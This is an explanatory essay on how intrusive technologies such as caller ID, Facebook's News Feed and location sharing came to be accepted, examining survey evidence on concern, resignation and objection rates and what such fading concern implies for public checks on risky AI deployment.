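# How intrusive technology becomes normal, and whether public concern can slow risky AI

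## What it means for a technology to become normal

Normalization is the process by which people come to treat a once-alarming technology as ordinary, whether or not they like it. A small example is caller ID, which American phone companies began selling in the late 1980s. For about $6.50 a month, plus $60 to $80 for a small screen, customers could see the number of an incoming call before picking up. Critics objected that callers would lose control over who had their number. In January 1990 the Los Angeles Times article *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller's Phone Number* reported talk of an "electronic peephole" and of Big Brother. California banned the service unless customers could block it, and in March 1992 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in *Barasch v. Bell Telephone Co* that caller ID broke the state's wiretapping law.

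The 1992 ban on caller ID by Pennsylvania's highest court did not last. By August 1996 the local phone company was mailing Pennsylvanians instructions on how to hide their numbers for free (Bell Atlantic, *Know How to Protect Your Privacy When You Call*, 1996). In 2020 eight in ten Americans said they generally don't answer their cellphone when an unknown number calls, a habit that depends on the phone displaying the number (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 2020). In October 2025 the federal telephone regulator proposed making a fuller version of the service compulsory. Under the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), phone companies would have to show the caller's verified name whenever the number is unlikely to be fake.

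Fading alarm of this kind can be read as the passing of a needless panic, as in the phrase "privacy panic cycle", or as the loss of a safeguard, a worry that the scholars Rhee and Selinger have raised about the governance of surveillance. Which reading is right matters for artificial intelligence because many people count on public concern to slow or stop dangerous deployments through purchases, votes, laws or lawsuits. The questions are how quickly such concern fades, why it fades, and how far anyone can rely on it to hold back dangerous uses of AI.

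### Use, worry and refusal

Whether a technology has become normal depends on what one measures. *Use* is the share of people who own or use it. *Stated concern* is the share who say in a survey that it worries or bothers them, and *stated acceptance* is the share who say in a survey that the technology or practice is acceptable. A person can find a technology acceptable on balance and still worry about it, so concern and acceptance are not opposites.

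The *objection rate* is the share of people who refuse, opt out or protest when they have a real chance to. That chance matters because people may stop refusing when it becomes harder, even if they still object. When caller ID reached California in July 1996, regulators required phone companies to let customers block their numbers on every call and to run a campaign explaining the privacy risks. Two years later, nearly half of Pacific Bell's customers were blocking, while more than a million others had bought the service, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *PacBell's Controversial Blocking Service to Begin*. The phone companies suspected that the campaign had scared people into a setting they didn't understand. Pacific Bell had already run advertisements against blocking, including one that read "Even your mother won't know it's you," quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Call Your Mother*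 (1996). In September 1998 it began giving customers a free feature that turned away calls from blocked numbers, which an analyst at a consumer group called an "enormous disincentive" to go on blocking. Any later fall in the number of blockers would therefore be weak evidence that Californians had grown comfortable with caller ID, because blockers now risked having their calls rejected.

*Risk tolerance* is how much possible harm people will put up with for a given benefit. To measure it, a researcher has to hold the benefit still and vary the harm. Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, did roughly this in a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Would they let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in return for discounts? 43% said yes. The interviewers then kept the discount the same and named things the store would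 work out from the purchases. Only 33% would still accept if the store inferred whether they bought low-fat food, 21% if it inferred the health of someone in the family, and 19% if it inferred their race or ethnicity. More than half of those who had agreed to the deal in general backed out of some specific version of it. (These are answers about an imaginary offer, and people at a real checkout may behave differently.)

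These measures can move in different directions at once. Take an invented gadget that collects data about a household and has a switch to stop the collecting, in a town of 100 adults:

| Out of 100 adults | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own the gadget | 20 | 70 |
| Owners who say it worries them | 5 | 35 |
| Non-owners who say it worries them | 35 | 20 |
| Everyone who says it worries them | 40 | 55 |
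| Owners who switch off the collecting | 5 | 7 |

Use rises from 20% to 70%, and stated concern rises from 40% to 55%. Both can rise because some people who worried in year 1 bought the gadget anyway, and some owners began to worry after buying it. The objection rate among owners, the only people who can switch the gadget off, falls from 25% (5 of 20) to 10% (7 of 70). The manufacturer could cite correct ownership figures as proof that the town had accepted the gadget, and a campaigner could cite correct figures showing that concern had grown.

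Surveys often publish only the totals for use and concern. If these add up to more than 100%, the excess is the smallest possible share of people who both use the technology and worry about it. In year 5 that is 70 + 55 − 100 = 25, so at least 25 of the 100 adults must be worried owners (the table shows 35). In year 1 the two figures add up to only 60, so the owners and the worriers could have been entirely different people.

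### Reassured, unaware or resigned

When complaints about a technology die down, some people may have learned that the harm is small. Others may have stopped noticing the technology, and others may still object as much as ever but have given up complaining. All three groups look the same from outside because they keep using the technology and say nothing.

Public acceptance of caller ID is usually attributed to learning. Smith (2019), in *Know Who's Calling?*, argues that people gradually decided that the privacy of the person receiving the call most needed protecting. They had some evidence to learn from, since New Jersey's phone company said that customers' requests to trace nuisance calls fell by 49% in one county over six months after the service arrived. But Smith's evidence that opinion changed is mostly a hit song and a horror film, with no survey of callers. Smith also gives part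 of the credit to concessions, above all the option of hiding one's number by dialing a short code. Americans therefore accepted a slightly different service from the one critics had fought, and when protest has changed a product, its later acceptance is not evidence that the protest was unnecessary.

Failing to notice is harder to document. Dormandy argues in *Digital whiplash* that digital surveillance gives few or no perceptible signs, and that human cognition is poorly suited to recognizing such a threat. This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement, but the supermarket answers fit it. People who accept a deal but reject it once an interviewer explains what it involves probably did not have the harm in mind the first time.

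*Resignation* means continuing to use something one objects to because refusing seems useless or too burdensome. In the 2015 survey, Turow and colleagues counted people as resigned if they agreed, in two separate places in a list of statements, that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed with both. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 2,014 adults in late summer 2022 for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, and 74% agreed with both. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Pacific Bell's treatment of people who blocked their numbers looks like an early case.

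Resigned people accepted the 2015 supermarket deal about as often as everybody else did. Of those who accepted, 57% were resigned, compared with 58% of the whole sample, and the survey found no correlation between resignation and acceptance. The 57% figure is therefore weaker support than it looks for Turow and colleagues' conclusion that resignation is why so many people seem to be striking bargains with their data. But only 32% of those who accepted believed in principle that such trades were fair, so most people who hand over their data do not endorse the exchange. That is enough to refute the claim that use proves consent. Resignation, measured this way, may also not be a distinct state of mind. In 2015, 84% agreed with the first statement and 65% with the second. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% would have agreed with both (0.84 × 0.65), compared with the 58% observed. The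 same calculation for 2022 gives 72%, compared with 74% observed. So the measure mostly picks up people who happen to hold two very common opinions.

Silence is weak evidence of contentment when refusing is hard, so a better way to tell these people apart is to change their situation and see how they respond. Those who had stopped noticing the harm may start to object again if they are reminded of it. Those who are resigned will opt out if they have an easy way to do so that works. People who have learned that the harm is small will mostly do nothing in either case.

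Writing on accidents uses the word "normalization" in a different sense. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, called O-rings, had caused problems on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Just before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. Vaughan found that the agency had consistently followed its own procedures, though she had expected to find managers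 breaking rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how engineers and managers together arrived at a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Normalization in this sense is an organization's tolerance of its own warning signs. The people concerned had the flight data, the training to read it and the authority to stop. The public has usually seen no test results, and its alarm can stay high while the engineers relax, or fade while they grow nervous.

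### What a survey can show

In the 2022 survey, 69% of adults aged 18 to 35 were resigned, against 80% of those over 75. This gap can't establish a trend, because a single survey records each generation at only one age and so fits two explanations equally well. People may grow more resigned as they age, in which case today's young adults will end up where the old are now and the national figure will hardly change. Or the difference between generations may persist as they age, in which case the national figure will gradually fall as older people die. This second process is *cohort replacement*, a change in public opinion that comes from younger people replacing older ones, with no individual changing their mind.

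A *repeated survey* asks a new sample the same question each time. It shows whether the total has changed, and it can follow a generation. People who were 18 to 35 in 2022 will be 28 to 45 in 2032, and a new sample of that age group will show whether their views have moved toward those of their elders. It cannot show which people changed their minds. A steady 50% might mean that nobody did, or that 20 people in every 100 started worrying while another 20 stopped. A repeated survey also depends on asking the question the same way each time. Turow's 2015 survey was by telephone, whereas nearly all respondents in 2022 answered online, and the wording changed from "come to accept" to "come to believe". These differences may account for some of the 16-point rise in resignation. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes a similar change in Pew's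 long-running question about AI, which in 2021 asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition.

A *panel study* questions the same people several times. It is the only one of these designs that can show whether an individual changed, or whether someone bought a gadget before or after their worry faded. But people drop out, and being asked about privacy every year may make participants think about it more. A panel that never recruits younger members also cannot detect cohort replacement. Polling firms call their standing groups of volunteers "panels" too, but a survey of such a group is a panel study only if someone compares the same members' answers over time. Even decades of good data leave some ambiguity, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. A smooth drift in opinion could come from ageing, generational change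 or events that affect everybody, and the analyst has to rely on an assumption from outside the data to choose between them.

All of this assumes that respondents answer sincerely. In a *probability sample*, the pollster picks people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, and nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. In an *opt-in poll*, people sign themselves up, often through online advertisements and for a small reward, and some rush through the questions to collect it. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, a result that made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). A month later, Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words and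 format. Its report, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, found that 3% of under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

Pew blames "bogus respondents", many of whom seem to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps to get past screening questions. In an earlier opt-in test, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. If 10 in every 100 respondents agree with everything, a true 3% becomes about 13%, while a true 60% becomes only 64%. Raising 3% to 20% would take about 18 such respondents in every 100. Pew grants that opt-in polls can predict elections about as well as traditional ones. But of all age groups, they measure young people least accurately, which matters for any claim that young people no longer mind some intrusive technology.

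Random selection does not remove every source of error. Only 4.5% of the people originally selected ended up in the 2022 resignation survey, by its own cumulative count, and weighting can correct only for differences the pollster knows about. Pew also warns that agree-or-disagree questions draw extra agreement from people who are confused or have no opinion, and Turow's measure of resignation consists of two such questions. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data and 80% agreed that they were not sure they were taking the right steps to protect it, so at least 49% agreed with both. Turow and colleagues suggest that people trust themselves more than they trust marketers. That may be true, but some respondents were probably just agreeing, and the 74% resignation figure is likely to be somewhat too high for the same reason.

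## Social media: the 2006 News Feed protest and later distrust

In the summer of 2006, Facebook was a two-year-old social network whose members were mostly American students. Members had to open a friend's profile page to find out what the friend had been doing. Early on Tuesday, September 5, the company changed this without notice by adding two features. News Feed filled each member's home page with a running list of what friends had just done on the site, and Mini-Feed put a similar list about the member on their own profile. The lists covered new friendships, groups joined and relationships ended, each with the time to the minute. Members could not turn News Feed off, Time (2006) reported the next day.

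That first morning Ben Parr, a third-year student at Northwestern University, created a Facebook group called "Students Against Facebook News Feed", told a few friends about it and left for a meeting. It had 13,000 members when he came back, 100,000 by 2 a.m. and 284,000 on Wednesday. News Feed sped this up by showing people whenever a friend joined a protest group, as Hagen reported in *News Feed irks users, causes Facebook rift* (2006). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered on Tuesday afternoon with a blog post titled "Calm Down. Breathe. We Hear You." The post described the site's existing privacy features and announced no changes.

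By Friday morning the group had more than 745,000 members, according to Time, and Zuckerberg apologized. "We really messed this one up," he wrote in an open letter, which the blog post *Facebook Eating Crow* (2006) reprints. Facebook kept the feed but added controls that programmers had spent two days building. According to a press release from Facebook (2006), members could now stop the feeds from announcing particular kinds of action, such as adding a friend, commenting on a photo or removing a relationship status, and could remove the times from Mini-Feed. The company also listed actions that the feeds never reported, including private messages and whose profiles a member looked at.

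These changes satisfied most of the protesters. Organizers said the changes dealt with most of their basic complaints, and a 17-year-old who had planned a rally outside Facebook's headquarters called it off, International Business Times reported. The group stopped growing, and had just over 744,000 members the following week, according to Teller's *Facebook.com News Feeds Cause Dissent*. By September 14, nine days after the launch, students had withdrawn their calls for a boycott. One freshman at Pepperdine University told Hagen that he still wanted Facebook to remove News Feed altogether, but he had left the protest group.

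Facebook had 9.5 million users at the time, so 745,000 was about 7.8% of them. But joining the protest group took less than a minute, and the site's total membership had grown every day since the launch. Facebook staff later remembered a larger protest. *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) describes a tenth-anniversary discussion at which one member of the original team recalled a protest group of more than a million. Another said that about 10% of users had threatened to close their accounts or boycott the site. If so, few of them can have done it, given the growth in membership.

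A month after the launch, Facebook's page views had risen by more than 40%, according to the web-traffic firm Alexa, after staying flat all year. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* presented this as a sign that users had widely accepted the feeds. The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because students had just gone back to college and the number of visitors fell from August to September. Parr's change of mind is better evidence. Two years after founding the protest group, he wrote that he no longer thought News Feed invaded anyone's privacy, and he asked his readers whether they could imagine Facebook without it. By 2016, more than 1.5 billion people used it every day.

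### Why it felt like stalking

InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes* reported that Parr had called the feature "too creepy, too stalker-esque" on his group's page. Facebook first defended the feed by saying it showed people only what they could already see. That was true of the contents of a profile, but profiles did not mark what had changed, so to spot a change people had to visit often enough to remember what used to be there. Students jokingly called such visits "Facebook stalking" and would not readily admit them to the person they were checking on, according to *Facebook Stalking*, a Harvard blog post that looked back on the episode two years later. News Feed openly did this checking for every user, all day.

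The feed made it much easier to keep track of friends' profiles. Hagen wrote that most students had 100 or more friends on the site. Without the feed, a student with 100 friends would have had to open 100 profiles every hour, or 2,400 a day, to learn of every change within an hour. The feed also exposed things that hardly anyone would have worked out before. A student at Brown University complained to Time that everybody would now know he had updated his profile at ten o'clock and so was not in class.

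In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, danah boyd (2008) attributes the outcry mainly to a sense of exposure and invasion, since anyone willing to make the effort could already reach the data. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2006) argues in *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* that the issue was control. Facebook's design had happened to make it hard to gather many friends' data in one place, and members had come to rely on that difficulty. Schneier pointed out that any outsider could write a program to gather the data. A free download called Facebook Stalker had already been doing much the same since August 17.

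For *Privacy as information access and illusory control* (2010), Hoadley, Xu and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen students and staff at Penn State University one month after the launch. Of the 290 who replied, 172 used Facebook. Among these users, 68% recalled a negative first reaction, and 49% said they were uncomfortable with the information the feeds provided. Two-thirds agreed that the same information had been available before but had become easier to get. Similarly, 78% said it was now easy to find out that a friend had changed their profile, while 58% said this had taken some digging before the launch.

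Hoadley and colleagues conclude that the feed made members feel less in control of who saw their information, but that this loss of control was "illusory" because nobody gained access to anything new. Their data provide better support for easier access than for a felt loss of control, because the questionnaire contained no question about control. One indirect sign is that users who had changed their privacy settings had more friends than those who had not, though they updated their profiles no more often. The size of the audience therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount they posted.

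The word "illusory" is harder to defend. If a fact takes 2,400 page visits a day to discover, most people will never learn it, and a feature that delivers it to all of them removes a real protection. Schneier thought members were under the illusion that they had ever controlled what they gave to Facebook, which could change its rules whenever it wanted.

The Penn State survey also shows how much the objection rate depends on what people have to do or give up to object. Nobody reported closing an account over News Feed. The 172 users were all current members and the other 118 respondents had never joined, so the survey found no former members at all. A sample of that size could still contain no quitters if the true quitting rate were as high as about 1.7%. Yet 49% had changed their privacy settings since the launch, and 55.5% said they had become less willing to reveal information about themselves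 online. Changing a setting took a few clicks and worked, and it didn't mean losing touch with friends, as quitting did.

### More users, less openness

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) found that Facebook users grew more guarded for several years after News Feed became ordinary. They recorded the same 5,076 profiles at Carnegie Mellon University seven times between 2005 and 2011, using an account with no friends so they could see exactly what a stranger on the campus network saw. The table shows two of their twelve items beside the share of all American adults who used social networking sites, from Perrin (2015), *Social Media Usage*.

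| Year | US adults using social networking sites | Carnegie Mellon profiles showing strangers a birthdate | Carnegie Mellon profiles showing strangers a hometown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7% | 86% | 79% |
| 2006 | 11% | 75% | no data |
| 2007 | no data | 65% | 61% |
| 2008 | 25% | 57% | 36% |
| 2009 | 38% | 22% | 14% |
| 2010 | 46% | 15% | 33% |
| 2011 | 50% | 13% | 41% |

Between 2005 and 2009, social media use among American adults rose more than fivefold, while the share of these profiles that showed strangers a birthdate fell by about three-quarters. The profiles belong to the same people throughout, so newcomers can't explain the fall. The protest had little visible effect on the figures. The share showing a birthdate fell from 86% to 75% over the year that included the protest, and by nearly as much again the following year. The steepest drop came between March 2008 and October 2009,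 when hardly anyone was still complaining about News Feed.

Stutzman and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of the risks and better controls may both have contributed. Age may also have played a part, since most of these people were undergraduates in 2005 and many were probably looking for work by 2009. Facebook, originally for students, also began to admit the general public in 2006, and members found themselves posting in front of relatives and employers.

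The trend partly reversed in 2010. The share showing a hometown rose from 14% to 33%, and the share showing favorite music rose from 14% to 37%, but the share showing a birthdate kept falling. Stutzman and colleagues attribute the reversal to two Facebook changes, new privacy settings in December 2009 and a new kind of linked profile in April 2010. The continued fall in visible birthdates supports their explanation, because people who had simply grown more relaxed about privacy would probably have shown their birthdates too. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the new settings had overridden users' existing choices to keep information private. Facebook agreed to a settlement that barred it from further deceptive privacy changes.

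Over the same years, users told their Facebook friends more about themselves, though Stutzman and colleagues have only qualitative evidence for this. Whatever members told friends also reached Facebook, sometimes third-party apps, and indirectly advertisers, the "silent listeners" of the paper's title. The controls that ended the 2006 protest let members hide things from one another but did not limit what the company collected.

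For *A Longitudinal Study of Social Media Privacy Behavior*, Andrew Boyd (2011; not danah boyd) surveyed a panel of 133 to 139 Canadians four times between April 2009 and December 2010. Their privacy concern rose until most answers were near the top of the scale. They also grew more distrustful of social networking sites and reported disclosing less. The shift began between December 2009 and May 2010, just after Facebook changed its settings.

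That timing points to the redesign, but the six people Andrew Boyd interviewed in early 2011 gave other reasons. Several had seen friends post things they would never post themselves. All of them knew that companies collected their data for commercial use, and one said, "Customized ads are just plain creepy." None had stopped using the sites, but they posted less, gave false details or accepted fewer friend requests. The panel was small and well educated, with about 30% holding postgraduate degrees, and the repeated questioning may have raised their concern. Still, the Carnegie Mellon profiles show people becoming more guarded in their behavior, and that evidence does not depend on survey answers.

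Use still kept climbing. Young adults led the growth, with the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who used social networking sites rising from 12% in 2005 to 63% in 2008. Among those 65 and older, the share was 2% in 2008 and 35% in 2015, when 65% of all adults were users. Pew Research Center found that in the first half of 2026, 84% of adults used YouTube, 70% used Facebook, 51% used Instagram and 37% used TikTok. Facebook's share has stayed between 68% and 71% in all of Pew's surveys of platform use since 2016. Distrust did not drive people off the site, and resignation may be part of the reason.

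### Australia's minimum age

The next alarm was about children. Since December 10, 2025, an Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that systematically fail to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about 34.8 million US dollars). In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

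So far, Australia's law has closed accounts more effectively than it has reduced use. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports on a two-year study that the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is running with more than 4,000 participants. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. If every account holder was also a user, the share using platforms without their own account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%, which suggests that some children lost their accounts and kept using social media.

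The declines in accounts were statistically significant on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reported that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the ban, and that their parents knew less about it than they had. The law is meant to protect children, but it gives those who break it a reason to hide their social media use. Children do not appear to have moved to AI chatbots instead, as the study found no statistically significant change in chatbot use, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

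A smaller study extends the evidence to July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 by researchers from James Cook University and Deakin University. Of the 136, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had lost one account and still had another. Daily use across the whole group was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The comparison could easily miss a modest fall, because the study was small and the two surveys covered different teenagers.

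Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. A child may have several accounts or open a new one, so the number of children kept off the platforms may be lower. The regulator blames the companies for the weak results, saying they failed to put effective age checks in place. It has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube since at least March 2026, so the law may have more effect as enforcement progresses.

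How late did the rule come? Half of American adults were using social networking sites by 2011, so Australia's age limit arrived about 14 years after mass use and 19 years after the News Feed protest. This estimate mixes two countries, and it depends on what counts as mass use. Among Americans under 30, use passed 50% between 2006 and 2008, which would make the lag 17 to 19 years. The American settlement with Facebook came much sooner, in 2011, but it bound a single company and dealt with deception. It did not restrict who could use the site or what the feed could show them. (General data-protection laws, which cover far more than social media, would give yet another figure.)

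### One concern or two

These events can all be seen as part of a dispute over control. In 2006 Facebook changed, without asking members, how their information reached other people, and in 2009 it made some of that information public again. The feed that students disliked for announcing their break-ups later shaped what news people read, as Ingram pointed out in 2016. Schneier warned in September 2006 that the company could rewrite the rules at will, and much of what people later resented fits that warning.

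But a remedy for one of these worries did little for the others. The students of 2006 were uneasy about being watched by people they knew. Facebook gave them privacy settings, and the protest was over within days. Those settings did not limit the company's own use of their data, which Andrew Boyd's interviewees objected to in 2011. Australia's age limit addresses another worry. The government has defended it by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. That comparison fits a product thought to harm young people and has little to do with who can see their profiles. In 2006 users protested on their own behalf, whereas with the age limit adults are acting for children, most of whom have kept using social media.

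People therefore had at least two separate concerns, and probably three. Objections to News Feed faded while distrust of Facebook grew, so Parr's change of heart is good evidence that people came to accept the feed but poor evidence that they came to trust the company. A 2008 poll that asked only about the feed might well have found growing acceptance, just when the Carnegie Mellon users were starting to hide their birthdates at the fastest rate. The 2006 protest also gave little warning of the worry about children that eventually produced an age limit. Students that September complained about stalking, clutter and classmates knowing when they had skipped a lecture.

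## Location tracking: from alarm to everyday sharing

Google Latitude, launched on February 4, 2009, showed people's live locations to their friends on a map, whereas News Feed had shown what they did on a website. Users had to sign up to appear on the map, and they chose who could see them and what location those people saw. Privacy International, a campaign group, still warned that it could be "a gift to stalkers, prying employers, jealous partners and obsessive friends", according to CRN's *Privacy Group*. In a message that Clarke (2009) forwarded to a mailing list in *PI discovers flaw in Google phone tracking system*, the group's director warned that somebody who got hold of another person's phone could switch Latitude on without the owner knowing. The opt-in rule would not protect the owner in that case. A blog post, *Critics Lose Their Bearings Over Google Latitude* (2009), called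 such criticism misplaced for a service that people had to choose to use.

At the launch, Google said it stored only a user's current location, according to Scientific American's *Google stalks friends, maps Mars, plunges into the ocean*. This changed nine months later, in November, when Google added a feature called Location History. In *Google Latitude Adds Location History and Alerts, Cranks Creepy Meter*, Boulton (2009) expected the feature to attract scrutiny from privacy critics.

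The next alarm came in February 2010 from Please Rob Me, a website that was partly a joke. Users of the app Foursquare "checked in" at bars, shops and offices to tell friends where they were, and some also posted their check-ins on Twitter, where anyone could read them. *When nobody's home and the whole world knows* (Metz, 2010) described how Please Rob Me collected these posts in a long list headed "Recent Empty Homes". One of the website's founders told Time that people were even checking in at the home addresses of their friends and family.

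In April 2011, Allan and Warden (2011) announced that iPhones and some iPads had been saving time-stamped coordinates in a hidden file, typically for about a year. Unlike Latitude and Foursquare users, the owners of these devices had not decided to share their location. The file was unencrypted, and every computer synced with the device held a copy. Allan and Warden found no evidence that the data left the owner's possession, so they told readers not to panic. Phone companies had always kept similar records, but outsiders needed a court order to see them. According to *Apple slammed over iPhone, iPad location tracking* (Robertson, 2011), some security experts had begun warning about Apple's logging a year earlier.

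Within a week Apple faced a lawsuit, a meeting request from the Illinois attorney general and a summons to a Senate hearing, according to headlines collected by MacDailyNews (2011). Apple (2011) replied that it was not tracking anyone. It said the file listed Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers around the phone, some more than 100 miles away, which helped the phone work out its position faster. But a dated list of nearby hotspots and towers is still a rough record of someone's travels. Apple also admitted two bugs. The phone kept up to a year of data when seven days would have been enough, and it sometimes went on updating the file after the owner had turned Location Services off. The company promised to fix both, stop copying the file into backups and later encrypt it.

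### Directions caught on before sharing did

Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about location services in May 2011, a few weeks after the iPhone story. The table combines those results, which INFOdocket's *New Statistics* (2011) summarized, with Pew's figures for 2012, 2013 (*Location-Based Services*) and 2015 (*More Americans using smartphones for getting directions, streaming TV*).

| Date | Smartphone owners who get directions or other local information | All adults who do | All adults who check in or share their location with friends |
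|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 55% | 23% | 4% |
| February 2012 | 74% | 41% | 10% |
| May 2013 | 74% | 45% | 7% |
| July 2015 | 90% | no data | no data |

The share of adults using smartphones to get directions or other local information nearly doubled in the nine months after May 2011. Smartphone ownership grew by about a third (from 35% to 46% of adults), as did the share of owners using their phones this way, and together these explain the whole increase. Pew reworded its question slightly, but hardly enough to produce a jump this large. If the iPhone scandal put people off, the effect was too small or too brief to show in these figures.

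Checking in, by contrast, declined after 2012. Google retired Latitude in August 2013 and moved location sharing to its social network, Google+, while Foursquare was playing down its points and badges in favor of recommendations. Yet 30% of adult social media users in 2013 had an account set to add their location to posts, compared with 14% who had ever done this in 2011 (again with different wording). Many people had probably grown bored with check-ins rather than more worried about privacy.

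Some people objected to location tracking but kept using maps on their phones. More than a third of adults who used phone apps had turned off location tracking at some point because of privacy concerns. Among app users aged 12 to 17, the figure was 46% in September 2012. Pew suggested that some of these teenagers were hiding their location from their parents, about half of whom had said in 2009 that they used the phone to monitor their child's location in some way.

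### Sharing with people one chooses

Live location sharing returned to Google Maps worldwide in March 2017, according to Reuters' *Google Maps Now Lets You Share Your Location With Friends and Colleagues* (2017). Location sharing is now common. CivicScience, a polling company that invites visitors to its web pages to answer questions, reports that 41% of American adults share their location with at least one person. The figure is 65% among those aged 18 to 29 and 24% among those 55 and over, though a single poll cannot show whether today's young adults will still share at 55. Among those who share, 52% share with a spouse or partner and 27% with friends.

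People who share their location worry about data theft almost as much as people who don't. In the CivicScience data, 88% of sharers and 90% of non-sharers were at least somewhat concerned about hackers stealing their personal data from companies. The question was about personal data in general, so the answers may not reflect how people feel about their location data.

Life360, which sells a family location-sharing app, reports much higher figures. Its *The State of the Modern Family* (2026) puts sharing at 77% for Gen Z and 50% for people over 65. The figure for people over 65 is about twice CivicScience's figure for people over 55. Life360 surveyed 1,000 adults through Pollfish, which finds respondents in mobile apps and on websites, so older people who rarely use a smartphone were unlikely to take part. The company also reports that 61% feel more positive about location sharing than when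 they began, but that figure would leave out anyone who tried it, disliked it and stopped.

The spread of smartphones probably explains some of the shift from alarm to everyday sharing. Sharing a location is of little use until people's friends and family have smartphones too, and most American adults did not have one in 2011. Caller ID and News Feed became acceptable partly because companies changed them, but product changes explain less here because Latitude already let people choose who could see their location in 2009.

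People mostly share their location with a handful of others. The University of Illinois' *How location sharing apps change the ways we communicate* describes an online survey by Ogolsky and colleagues of people in the United States and Britain. Respondents shared their location with an average of 3.86 people, most often a romantic partner, followed by friends, siblings and parents. The numbers ran from 1 to 83, so a few people who shared widely may have pulled the average up. Everyone in the sample shared with at least one person, so the study can't show how common sharing is. Safety was the main reason for sharing with parents and children, while convenience, such as knowing when to start dinner, mattered most with partners and friends. Others had shared with a whole group of friends for fun and then forgotten about it. A few mentioned pressure from a partner or relatives, which is a milder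 form of what Privacy International had feared.

Ogolsky calls the safety of location sharing "an illusion", because knowing that a partner is 50 miles away doesn't make it possible to help them. He also thinks that younger generations have a fundamentally different idea of what should be private. *Intimate surveillance of the ordinary*, by Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues, describes quite strict ideas about privacy among teenagers in Belgium. Researchers from Ghent and Hasselt universities held 21 focus groups in early 2025 with 147 pupils aged 13 to 16. Most of the pupils used location tracking with parents, friends or both, and generally thought it "not a big deal". But they expected it to stay among people they trusted, and they didn't want anyone watching all the time. They also thought it should only confirm what the other person already expected, such as that they were on their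 way home from school. They felt that parents who used it to check up on them were showing a lack of trust.

When somebody broke these rules, pupils jokingly called them a "stalker", a label that one girl applied to her grandmother. One girl paused her location because her best friend was checking it every 20 minutes. Pupils commonly stopped sharing their location with a friend, but doing this to a parent was controversial, so some left their phone at a friend's house before going somewhere they weren't supposed to be, and a few used a second phone.

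Dereymaeker and colleagues point out that these limits undermine the safety that pupils gave as their main reason for sharing, since nobody can step in quickly if nobody is supposed to be looking. The pupils were partly aware of this, and ridiculed the idea that a kidnapper would let them keep their phone. Classroom focus groups can't show how many teenagers follow such rules, and some pupils may have exaggerated their independence in front of classmates. But they do show that teenagers who call sharing "not a big deal" may accept it only within fairly narrow limits. These teenagers set limits on tracking by calling some of it "stalking", the same word students used in 2006 to complain about News Feed.

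The danger that critics saw in 2009 also remains. *Gen Z's latest tech craze is tracking each other's exact whereabouts* (Taylor, 2023) cites an ExpressVPN survey in which as many as one in four people said they regularly tracked an ex-partner's live location. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so its figure warrants the same caution as Life360's.

### What people answer when companies ask

A location shared with a friend also passes through a company's servers. People seem to judge the two kinds of access differently. A communications lecturer told Taylor that he knew people who refused to own an Alexa speaker because they thought it was listening, while others sent out tracking data without a thought. Police can get location records from phone companies with a court order, and since nobody asks the phone's owner first, there is no refusal rate to measure. (Whether people can legally expect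 such records to stay private is a separate question.)

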